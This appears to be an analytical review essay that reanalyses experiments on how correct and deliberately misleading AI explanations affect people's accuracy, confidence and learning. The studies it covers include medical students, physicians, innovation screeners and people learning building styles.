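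Khanna and colleagues also split people more finely, into quarters by accuracy, but their results for the most accurate quarter are inconsistent. They report that explanations left this quarter 2.0 points worse off overall. They also report effects of +4.2 points when the AI was right and −10.0 when it was wrong, which give a small net gain of 0.4 points at 73% AI accuracy. People who are often right without help seem to have more to lose from a misleading explanation, but whether explanations make them worse off on average remains open.

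### How accurate must the AI be?

If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of adding explanations is:

6.3 × *p* − 4.9 × (1 − *p*)

At 73% accuracy, the net gain is 4.6 − 1.3, or about 3.3 points. It falls to zero when *p* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, and below that accuracy explanations would do more harm than good.

Taken at face value, the 44% break-even point is reassuring, because no one should consult an AI that is right 44% of the time on questions that students get 62% right alone. But the estimate is rough. Combining the smallest gain in the confidence interval with the largest loss raises it to 62%, and combining the largest gain with the smallest loss lowers it to 19%.

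The calculation also assumes that the two effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which they probably wouldn't. These students knew that the AI was usually right, and they saw the correct answer after every case. If they had known that it was wrong half the time, they might well have read its reasons more sceptically. With a much more accurate AI, the few remaining errors might be the hardest ones to spot.

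Another assumption is that a point gained is worth as much as a point lost. In a hospital, whether that holds depends on the cases. Suppose the AI is right mainly on routine choices between similar drugs and wrong mainly on patients with unusual reactions. If a point lost on the second kind of case does about 3.5 times as much harm as a point gained on the first does good, the benefit disappears at 73% accuracy.

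The average score can also rise while people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Hospitals keep a doctor in charge of the decision partly to catch those mistakes. When the AI is right, accepting its answer would do just as well. Accepting every answer would have scored 73.4% here, compared with 72.1% for students who saw flat advice with explanations and 70.4% for those who saw probabilities with explanations. The students' average gain is about what we'd expect if they moved closer to copying an AI that knew more than they did.

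Checking matters in the other 27% of cases, when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the share of points students put on the right drug fell by a third, from 14.3% to 9.4%. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would still record an improvement. With a more accurate AI, the problem would be even harder to see in the average. At 95% accuracy, the formula gives a net gain of 5.7 points, even though the share of points on the right drug would still fall by a third whenever the AI was wrong.

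### More agreement without more accuracy

Explanations may not improve people's average performance, even when the AI is usually right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

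Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the drug experiment. Suppose explanations make people agree with the AI 5 percentage points more often, whether its advice is right or wrong. With two possible answers and an AI that is right 70% of the time, agreeing more with right advice raises accuracy by 3.5 points, and agreeing more with wrong advice lowers it by 1.5. The net gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 80 people per type of explanation and 20 questions each. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues also found signs that the more persuasive texts made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely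 persuasive texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness was not the only thing that varied.

### Physicians with flawed advice

Errors can lower performance by much more than 5 points when they affect the AI's whole output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

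| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single flawed recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the average loss, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

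The trial is good evidence that trained physicians who are free to ignore an AI can still follow its wrong advice. It doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes only two groups, which differ in whether the recommendations contain errors, and no group that gets recommendations without explanations. The reasoning score makes the effects of the answer and the explanation even harder to separate, because graders gave credit for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for the proposed next steps, as well as for the diagnosis itself. A physician who reached the right diagnosis could therefore still lose points for borrowing a flawed argument.

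There was also no group without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

### Rejecting promising ideas

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the explanation separately from that of the answer in a real organisation, MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 early-stage submissions to a health equity challenge and decided which should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

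People with either kind of AI help were 9 points more likely to reject a submission than people without it. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, meaning facts that a screener could look up in the application. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. The pattern held for both experts and volunteers. People may rely on the AI's argument most when they can't easily check it.

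People can be right to follow the AI more often, so the researchers later compared the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. According to the most recent summary, an abstract for a November 2026 talk hosted by the innovation research group TECHNIS, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. Explanations made people especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, which substantially increased false negatives. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes these as ideas that the evaluators rejected but the expert panel wanted to advance.

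*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that people screened better with AI recommendations than alone, with or without explanations, and that the explanations added no further improvement. But the 2026 abstract reports an improvement only from recommendations without explanations. Both versions report that explanations increased compliance without improving decisions, so that finding is more secure.

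"Wrong" is also less clear-cut here than in an exam question. The benchmark is a panel's judgment about which ideas deserved another look, and the panel had four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research. Some of the rejected ideas might have failed anyway. The same summary says that explanations reduced the opposite error, advancing ideas the experts would have rejected, which would help explain why overall quality did not improve.

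Turning down a promising idea at this stage is worse than letting a weak one through. The next reviewers can still reject a weak idea, but they never see an idea that the first screener turned down.

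## What did the three-group trial with medical students find?

Misleading explanations cut medical students' accuracy from 21% to 9%, while correct explanations left it almost unchanged at 23%. Teng and colleagues concluded that, for these students and this task, false explanations hurt more than correct ones help. The harm is well supported, but the comparison with correct explanations is much less certain because the students seem to have been guessing and the correct explanations may not have told them which answer to choose.

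### Design and main result

The trial randomly assigned 111 students to three groups of 37. All had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). One group worked without AI, another read a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and the third read a misleading one.

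*Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), describes the misleading explanations as plausible but wrong. Many drew a flawed conclusion from accurate premises. The researchers kept the two kinds of explanation similar in length and format. Solan's figures come from an unedited early version of the paper, so small details may have changed.

A score of 21% is about five questions out of 25, and 9% is a little over two, so misleading explanations lowered the average student's score by three questions. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10. The reported odds ratio is about 0.36.

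A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming the answers are independent, the 12-point gap is about seven times its standard error. Accounting for differences between students and between questions would lower that ratio, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

However, the trial had no group that received advice without an explanation. Simply being told that the answer was C might have misled many of these students too, as wrong advice without reasons did in the drug experiment.

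### Where the answers went

Each misleading explanation supported one wrong option. Teng and colleagues called it a "commission error" when a student chose that option. Commission errors made up 70% of errors in the misleading-explanation group, 30% in the correct-explanation group and 25% in the no-AI group.

Those percentages are shares of wrong answers only. Multiplying them by each group's error rate gives the share of all answers that went to each kind of option.

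| Share of all answers | No AI | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong option that the misleading explanation argued for | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| Any other wrong option | 59% | 54% | 27% |

The misleading explanations therefore moved about 44% of all answers to the option they supported. Accuracy fell much less, by 12 points, because most of those answers would have been wrong anyway.

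The results are almost exactly what we would expect if students reading misleading explanations adopted the promoted option about 55% of the time and otherwise answered as the no-AI group did. Under that assumption, they would pick the promoted option 64% of the time, the right one 9% or 10% of the time, and another wrong one 27% of the time. Right answers and other wrong answers fell by about the same proportion, so students who would have answered correctly were about as likely to be swayed as those who would have chosen another wrong option.

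This harm differs from the harm in the drug experiment, where most of the loss came from students who had ranked the right drug first and then changed their answer. Teng and colleagues' students may have known very little to begin with.

### Were the students guessing?

The no-AI group chose the right answer 21% of the time, the option that the misleading explanation argued for 20% of the time, and one of the other three options 59% of the time. Guessing among the five options would produce 20%, 20% and 60%.

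Neither the trial's abstract nor Solan's report gives the number of answer options per question. USMLE's *Step 1 Test Question Formats* describes the real exam's questions as having four or more options, and uses the letters A to E as its example. The trial's questions were written in the style of the exam and may not match its format exactly, but they probably had five options.

If the questions had four options, guessing would give 25%, so the no-AI group's 21% would be slightly worse than chance. This can happen when questions contain tempting wrong options. But only a fifth of the no-AI group's answers were the option that the misleading explanations argued for, so that option wasn't especially tempting on its own. If there were six or more options, 21% would be above chance, and the students would have known a little.

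The students had completed their foundational courses, so an average at chance suggests that the questions were much too hard for them. By comparison, the clinical-year students in the drug experiment averaged about 62% on five-option questions before they saw any advice. An average at chance doesn't prove that every student guessed on every question, since some may have known a few answers and fallen for traps on others.

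If the students were guessing, the trial mostly tests how people respond to a confident argument about something they don't understand. That is useful to know because beginners do consult chatbots about such things, but it is weak evidence about whether a misleading explanation can overturn something a student has learned. The odds ratio of 0.36 also may not hold for students who know more. If it did, students who were right 60% of the time would see their accuracy fall by 25 points, to about 35%. They might instead recognise more of the false explanations and lose much less.

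Scores near chance do not explain why correct explanations didn't help, because accuracy could still have risen by 79 points. It could have fallen by only 21, so a floor effect would hide some of the harm.

### Why didn't correct explanations help?

Misleading explanations lowered scores by about 10 points more than correct ones raised them. The standard error of that gap is roughly 3 points, again treating answers as independent, so a direct test would probably find the difference statistically significant, though its cause is harder to determine.

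Students who can't tell a true explanation from a false one should follow both about equally often. If students had followed correct explanations as often as misleading ones, about 64% of answers in the group given correct explanations would have been right, but only 23% were. Under the simple model used to calculate the 64%, students adopted the answer in a misleading explanation 55% of the time and the answer in a correct one about 3% of the time.

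Beginners are unlikely to have rejected nearly every correct explanation and accepted most of the misleading ones. Both kinds raised their confidence by almost the same amount, so they didn't seem to distrust the correct ones.

The most likely reason is that each misleading explanation pointed to a particular option, while a correct one might only have described the relevant medicine and left the student to work out which option it favoured. The misleading explanations must have pointed to particular wrong options, because the researchers could count how often students chose them. For example, if a question described a patient with chest pain, "The pattern on this trace means the answer is pericarditis" would give the answer away even to someone who had never heard of pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), but a true paragraph about how inflammation changes the trace would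 not.

If that is how the explanations differed, the trial compared giving students a wrong answer with teaching them some background, and the asymmetry in its results comes from the materials. If the correct explanations did name the right option just as plainly, the result is much more surprising, and it is unclear why correct advice had almost no effect. The researchers may have written the misleading texts to persuade, while the correct ones were accurate but dull or technical. Matching length and format wouldn't remove that difference.

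Other experiments suggest that people usually benefit when an AI gives them the right answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, accuracy rose significantly, to 49.8%, after participants saw the AI's predicted answer. The explanation that followed raised their confidence (p = .010) but not their accuracy. A correct explanation without an answer might well not improve scores.

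Two trials with a no-AI group found similar results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial, students who had a language model's support diagnosed more accurately than students who didn't. They also did better than the model alone, so copying can't explain the whole gain. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, those who saw a misleading recommendation before making their own judgment did worse than the no-AI group (odds ratio 0.577, 95% confidence interval 0.436 to 0.764). Those who saw a recommendation that matched the experts' answer did better than the no-AI group. The researchers warn that the groups also differed in how they reviewed the cases, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the AI.

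None of these studies used Teng and colleagues' questions or explanations, so they can't settle what happened in that trial. But they make it unlikely that novices generally ignore correct help from an AI.

### Confidence without accuracy

Students rated their confidence on a three-point scale. The average was 1.42 without AI, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. According to Solan, students who read explanations were more confident even when their answers were wrong.

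The correct explanations also had a drawback. They raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale, while accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Students in that group were still wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Almost any explanation can raise confidence, whether or not it is false.

Calibration did differ between the two groups. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. For the misled students, confidence was therefore not a useful guide to which answers to check.

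This finding is based on only about 83 right answers (9% across 37 students and 25 questions), or just over two per student. With so few, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The abstract cautiously states that the misleading group "showed no evidence of confidence calibration". Calling this a *loss* of calibration goes further, because it assumes that the students would have been calibrated without the explanations. They may not have been if they were guessing, since people have little reason to feel more confident in the guesses that happen to be right.

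### Which questions, and which falsehoods?

Some misleading explanations swayed far more students than others. On the highly persuasive items, 82% of students in the misleading group chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those without AI. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

If the researchers sorted the items into halves by how many students fell for them, chance would account for some of the gap between the halves. With 37 students per item, a gap of about 13 points could appear even if all the explanations were equally persuasive. The observed gap was 40 points, so most of it probably reflects real differences between the items.

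The size of the overall harm therefore depends on the mix of items. If students would have scored 21% on either kind of item without AI, then by the same simple model their accuracy would have fallen to about 16% on a test of only the less persuasive items and to about 5% on a test of only the highly persuasive ones. The reported 9% is an average over the falsehoods that the researchers used.

How the researchers chose the questions matters for the same reason. A random draw from a large question bank would fairly show how misleading explanations affect answers to that kind of exam question. If the researchers picked questions that students usually get wrong, that choice partly explains the low scores. It also means the students were more likely to lack the knowledge that might have helped them use a correct explanation or resist a false one. If they picked questions that were easy to write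 convincing false arguments for, the 9% overstates the harm from an ordinary set of errors. And if they tested the misleading explanations for persuasiveness but checked the correct ones only for accuracy, they created some of the asymmetry themselves.

Teng and colleagues used explanations that were either fully correct or fully incorrect, to give themselves the best chance of detecting an effect. They say this may overstate the harm from real AI output, which often mixes correct and incorrect information. They also note that all the students were juniors from one geographic area. As in the building study, each participant saw only one kind of explanation, which could distort the effect in either direction.

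### What the result means for teaching

Teng and colleagues call the asymmetry a fundamental safety challenge for AI in medical education, and want teaching to shift towards "building learners' critical appraisal skills". The trial didn't test this advice, though it may be good. If the students were performing at chance, they probably lacked the medical knowledge to spot a flawed argument, and general scepticism might have made them doubt the correct explanations just as much. Flawed recommendations lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained in critical evaluation.

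The case for restricting AI explanations depends heavily on why the correct ones helped so little. Taken at face value, a 2-point gain from correct explanations and a 12-point loss from misleading ones mean that the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for its explanations to do more good than harm. The true gain could also be zero, in which case any misleading explanations would cause a net loss. But if correct explanations named the answer and students followed them as readily as the misleading ones, the gain would be about 43 points and the break-even accuracy only 22%. These figures are as rough as the break-even estimate for the drug experiment, but they show how much depends on whether the correct explanations named the answer.

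Some later work claims more than the trial can support. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for deciding which clinical tasks a trainee should share with an AI. They list Teng and colleagues' trial as direct, randomized evidence of "mis-skilling", in which a learner absorbs incorrect ideas from an AI and mistakes this for real learning.

The trial fits one part of their account, that plausible errors get past learners who know too little to check them. It doesn't show that the errors stayed with anyone, because the scores measure how students performed with help, not what they learned. Someone who chose a wrong diagnosis because of the text's false reasoning might have remembered that reasoning for months or forgotten it by the next question.

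## What do people learn from wrong explanations?

In the building study, a short experiment, people who read a dozen wrong explanations for right answers improved at the task almost as much as people who read correct ones. The study tested participants alone before and after the AI's help. Those who read wrong explanations did worse, however, when they had to describe the styles in words. Misplaced heatmaps did more harm in another experiment, where participants had little else to learn from. But correct explanations often teach people very little too, so wrong ones may not reduce learning by much.

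### Twelve right labels with the wrong reasons

Spitzer and colleagues wanted a task that most people can't do well at first. With advice from architecture researchers, they picked three building styles that share features and are easy to confuse. The 160 participants took about 15 minutes on average and earned a small bonus for every right answer. Because the AI's label was always right, the groups differed only in whether they saw it and what reasons came with it.

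| | First test, alone | With the group's help | Final test, alone | Change between tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.7 |
| Advice with correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Advice with wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

Each group had 40 people and each test had six buildings, so each group gave 240 answers per test. The advice-only group and the group with correct explanations each got 33 more answers right on the final test than on the first. The group with wrong explanations got 27 more right, and the no-AI group got seven fewer. The group with wrong explanations therefore improved by six fewer answers than the advice-only group, which is 2.5 percentage points, or about one answer for every seven people. The confidence interval for that difference is very wide,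 from 17 percentage points worse to 12 points better.

In the journal version of the study, Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the data don't support their hypothesis that wrong explanations lower later accuracy. They still report in the abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, a claim the gains don't support. Baer and colleagues repeat that claim in their summary of the study.

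People probably learned mostly from the labels. Someone who sees four buildings marked "Georgian" can learn what Georgian buildings look like without reading an explanation. The no-AI group saw the same number of photographs without labels and didn't improve. The wrong-explanation group gained 14 points more than the no-AI group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the wrong explanations are an unlikely cause of it.

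The false reasons may also have been hard to learn because they didn't form a consistent rule. They cited features of the other styles, so a participant might have read that one Georgian building had the vertical lines of Art Deco and the next had the curves of Art Nouveau. Participants would probably have remembered a single false rule better if it had been repeated twelve times.

### A head start for one group

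Wrong explanations look worse when judged by final scores than by gains. People who had read correct explanations finished 9.2 points ahead of people who had read wrong ones, but they were already 6.7 points ahead on the first test, before anyone had seen the AI's help. That lead arose by chance in the random assignment and accounts for nearly three-quarters of the final gap.

Subtracting the whole lead may overcorrect, though. A test of six photographs is noisy, so part of the lead was probably lucky guessing that wouldn't have carried over to a second test. In that case, correct explanations helped a little more than the gains suggest. Adjusting for each person's first score would most likely put the difference between correct and wrong explanations between 2.5 and 9.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues' regression for the final scores adjusts for workload, trust in AI, experience with AI and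 how useful people found it, but not for the first score.

The head start may also explain part of the gap during the middle stage, when people with correct explanations scored 6.5 points higher than people with wrong ones. Every mistake at that stage was a rejection of a correct label, and people who know the styles better have less reason to reject one. People with wrong explanations scored 1.9 points lower than the advice-only group, which was not a significant difference.

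Spitzer and colleagues also compare people's accuracy with the AI's help to their accuracy after it was removed. Accuracy dropped by 22.7 points after wrong explanations, 22.5 after advice alone, 20.0 after correct explanations and 9.6 in the no-AI group. They take the larger drops as a sign that people retained less. But people who can copy correct labels from the AI will lose more accuracy when it is removed than people who never had it, even if both have learned the same amount. Accuracy fell even in the no-AI group, perhaps because participants could reopen the style descriptions during the middle stage, or because the last set of buildings was harder.

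### Describing the styles

After the final test, participants explained each style in their own words. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the descriptions everyone had read at the start, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

| | Description score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| No AI | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 60.0% |
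| Advice with wrong explanation | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations scored 7.8 points below the advice-only group, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is the study's best evidence that wrong explanations affected what people knew afterward. But they scored only 2.6 points below the no-AI group, which could easily be chance. Nobody described the styles before getting the AI's help, so it isn't clear whether the wrong explanations made people forget something or just kept them from learning what the advice-only group learned.

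The score is also an odd measure of understanding because it depends so much on how well participants remember the introduction. In a sample answer that Spitzer and colleagues published, a participant described Art Deco by its "angular, upward-pointing lines" and its mix of stucco, terra-cotta and metals. This is close to the original description's wording, and it scored 4.33 out of 5. A participant who had learned from the AI that Georgian buildings have sash windows and columned doorways might have got less credit for it, since the reference text mentions neither. This could be why correct explanations didn't raise the score above that of the advice-only group.

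After wrong explanations, people classified buildings about as well as the advice-only group did (63.3% and 65.4%) but described the styles less well. They may have learned to classify mainly by looking and to describe mainly by reading. If so, false explanations would interfere more with their descriptions. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term from experiments in which misleading information distorts people's memory of an event.

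People given wrong explanations also rated the task as more demanding (33.6% on the workload scale) than people given correct explanations (28.3%) or advice alone (28.8%). The group without AI gave the highest rating, 35.4%. The researchers report no test of these differences. Some participants given wrong explanations may have been trying to reconcile the text with the photograph.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the person has to do next. A volunteer sorting photographs of buildings needs the right label, but a student defending an answer in an exam also needs the reason. So does anyone trying to identify a Georgian building with unusually strong vertical lines.

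### Misplaced highlights

Participants in the building study could fall back on the labels and the descriptions they had read. Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves made this much harder. Participants saw the AI's real answer after each practice item, but the answer was of little use without a highlight showing which part of the curve it depended on.

The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and assigned about 50 to each level of overlap. Guessing would score 50% on the test. Afterward, participants wrote down the pattern they thought the AI used.

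| Overlap of highlight and meaningful stretch | Accuracy in predicting the AI's answer | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Worse highlights reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. With fully correct highlights, scores clustered in two places: 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

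Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which people can no longer find the rule. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points at the first step down, 8.1 at the second, and only 1.9 at the third, where their test ruled out a loss of 10 points or more. This pattern fits a threshold, but it also fits a steady decline, because scores were already near the floor and had little room to fall further. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small errors are harmless.

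A highlight with 70% overlap was nearly useless, even though it still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it, but a beginner has to work out what the highlighted stretches have in common. A highlight that cuts off one side of a peak and includes the neighbouring wiggles can make the peak look like a slope. Many participants named something other than peaks and valleys, such as an overall trend or how much the curve varied. Some of those who saw displaced highlights may have described what they were shown quite accurately.

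The highlights were equally misplaced in practice and in the test, so the experiment can't show whether people failed to learn the rule or failed to apply it. Average accuracy during practice suggests a learning problem, because it rose clearly above chance only in the group with fully correct highlights, starting at the seventh curve. A cleaner test would train people on displaced highlights and then give everyone correct ones. The study also had no group without highlights, so it doesn't show whether a badly placed highlight is worse than none.

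Here, "70% correct" describes a single highlight shifted sideways. That has no obvious equivalent in a paragraph where three statements out of ten are false, because a reader might ignore the false statements, or one of them might be the only statement that matters.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Nearly half of the people who predicted well with perfect highlights did not name the right rule. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 curves correctly, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the highlighting.

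The mismatch may have arisen partly because some people learned to link the highlighted shape with a class without putting the link into words, much as people can recognise a face they couldn't describe. Others may have had the right idea but expressed it badly. The two researchers who coded the answers initially agreed on 86.5% of them, so some of the mismatch is probably noise in the coding. Baer and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

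Some people also named the right rule without predicting well. With 85% overlap, 17 people named it, slightly more than with perfect highlights, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter doesn't help much if the highlight partly misses them.

People's own sense of understanding was also unreliable. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Almost nobody did much better than chance with 70% or 55% overlap, but 40% still agreed at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%.

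Both experiments suggest that checking only whether people answer correctly can miss a false belief. In the building study, participants who had read wrong explanations would have looked nearly normal if the researchers had only asked them to classify buildings. A teacher who saw nine good predictors get 16 or more answers right would have had no reason to suspect that they had the rule wrong. It is less clear how long such false beliefs last or how often they cause later mistakes, because Spitzer and colleagues tested people within minutes and Baer and colleagues never took the highlights away.

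### Do correct explanations teach anything?

If correct explanations teach people little, we should expect only a small difference between correct and wrong ones. In the building study, correct explanations added nothing to the gain from the label alone. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports a similar result and partly explains it.

Their participants saw two meals and had to pick the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question turned on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The fact came up three times with different meals: once to measure what the person already knew, once with some kind of help and once to measure learning. The researchers expressed the result as a share of the possible change. If the score rose, learning was

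(final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

so 0.3 means that a person closed 30% of the gap to a perfect score. If it fell, they divided by the first score instead.

Every experiment compared the simulated AI with two kinds of ordinary feedback. One showed people only whether they were right, and the other also gave the relevant fact, in the same words the AI used.

| What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | With right-or-wrong feedback | With feedback and the fact |
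|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation, before the person chose | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person's first choice | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without an answer | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When the AI gave the answer and the explanation, people made better choices at the time but learned no more than people who were told only "Correct" or "Not quite". Making people choose first didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to. But when the AI gave only the explanation and left people to work out from it which meal to choose, they learned as much as they did from the best feedback. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with new participants and got the same pattern.

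The fact was worded the same way throughout, so its quality can't explain the difference. Gajos and Mamykina think people have to process the explanation when they get it alone, but not when they also get the answer. The difference could also come from green arrows on the screen, which pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the answer otherwise, and may have drawn people's eyes.

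In the trial with medical students, correct explanations barely raised accuracy, perhaps because they didn't name the right option. In this study, by contrast, explanations without an answer improved people's choices immediately. But choosing the plate with the avocado after reading that "avocados are a significant source of fat" takes far less knowledge than working out the right diagnosis from a true paragraph about medicine.

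A label alone taught people a lot about buildings, while an answer with an explanation taught them little about food, probably because the tasks differ. The twelve labelled photographs of buildings included four of each of three styles, and the style was visible in every picture. In the food study, the AI helped with each fact only once, and someone who learns that the left-hand meal has more fat still doesn't know which ingredient is responsible.

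### Bees, exercise plans and CT scans

Labels don't always teach people to classify pictures either. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 online workers to tell apart three very similar species of wild bee. The workers identified ten photographs alone, then ten with an AI's help, then ten alone again. Two groups saw only the AI's answer, one with its confidence and one without. The other four also saw an explanation, either relevant visual features or similar photographs. In all six groups, accuracy rose with the AI's help and returned to roughly its starting level when the workers were alone again.

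The workers had little reason to study the explanations, since they earned six cents per batch of tasks. When the AI was wrong, people shown similar photographs gave its wrong answer 63% or 69% of the time, depending on the method that chose the photographs, compared with 47% for people who saw only the AI's answer. There was no sign that the two groups shown photographs did worse than the others afterwards, but each person saw only a few wrong answers, so any damage to later accuracy would have been hard to detect.

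The content of an explanation can affect learning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had participants choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the one an untrained person would probably make, for example by pointing out that running is better than pilates for losing weight because running is cardio.

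After adjustment for their first scores, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right on five new cases without AI, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had worked without AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant, but the difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not significant after correction. There was no advice-only group, so some of the gain over no AI may again have come from seeing the AI's answers rather than its explanations. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% during the middle stage, but only from the groups with AI, which would raise those groups' average scores a little relative to the no-AI group. This shouldn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

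In the exercise study, the AI was right in only about 71% of cases, and when it was wrong, it recommended the exercise that an untrained person would be likely to choose. Participants therefore read several plausible arguments for wrong answers, each of which may have reinforced a common mistake. They still learned on average. Everyone with AI help got the same mix of correct and misleading explanations, so the study can't show how much more they would have learned without the misleading ones.

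The most encouraging results come from people with a professional reason to learn. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, in which 576 medical novices trained to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, novices who had an AI's help during training were more accurate later, with or without the AI. In the second, AI help during an earlier round of diagnosis improved novices' later unaided work. The AI in the first experiment gave a probability of cancer and highlighted the relevant parts of the scan, so the novices may have learned from its answers, its explanations or both.

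However, novices trained with the AI's help were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another than novices who got its help only while making diagnoses. Shared mistakes matter when several doctors review a case. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same scans, that falls to 80%. The trainees may have absorbed some of the AI's errors or learned a sound method that fails on the same cases. In either case, a false explanation given to a whole class could do more harm than the average score reflects, because classmates would be poorly placed to correct one another.

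### A tutor that is right for the wrong reason

People who use a chatbot as a tutor want to learn, so its explanations should matter more than those of a program that labels photographs. The evidence on whether they help people learn is mixed even when the explanations are correct. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. A typical problem gave the total length of fencing and asked for an equation relating the two sides of a rectangular yard. None of the adults could solve a basic version at the start.

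Participants attempted three practice problems and got feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. A second also read a standard explanation, and a third read that explanation plus a note from a language model about their mistake. In the fourth group, a chatbot asked leading questions until the person found the equation or ran out of turns.

On harder versions of the practice problems, the three groups that got some form of explanation did somewhat better on average than the group that saw only the answer (an equation), but the difference was not significant (p = .094). That average includes the group with the questioning chatbot, which scored 9 points higher than the two groups that only read explanations, so those two groups probably scored even closer to the equation-only group. The personal note about each mistake also made no detectable difference.

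The groups with explanations still rated their feedback as more helpful than the equation-only group did, by almost half a standard deviation, and felt better prepared for the test. So people's ratings could make an explanation look valuable when it has taught them almost nothing, and there is no obvious reason why they would rate a false explanation lower.

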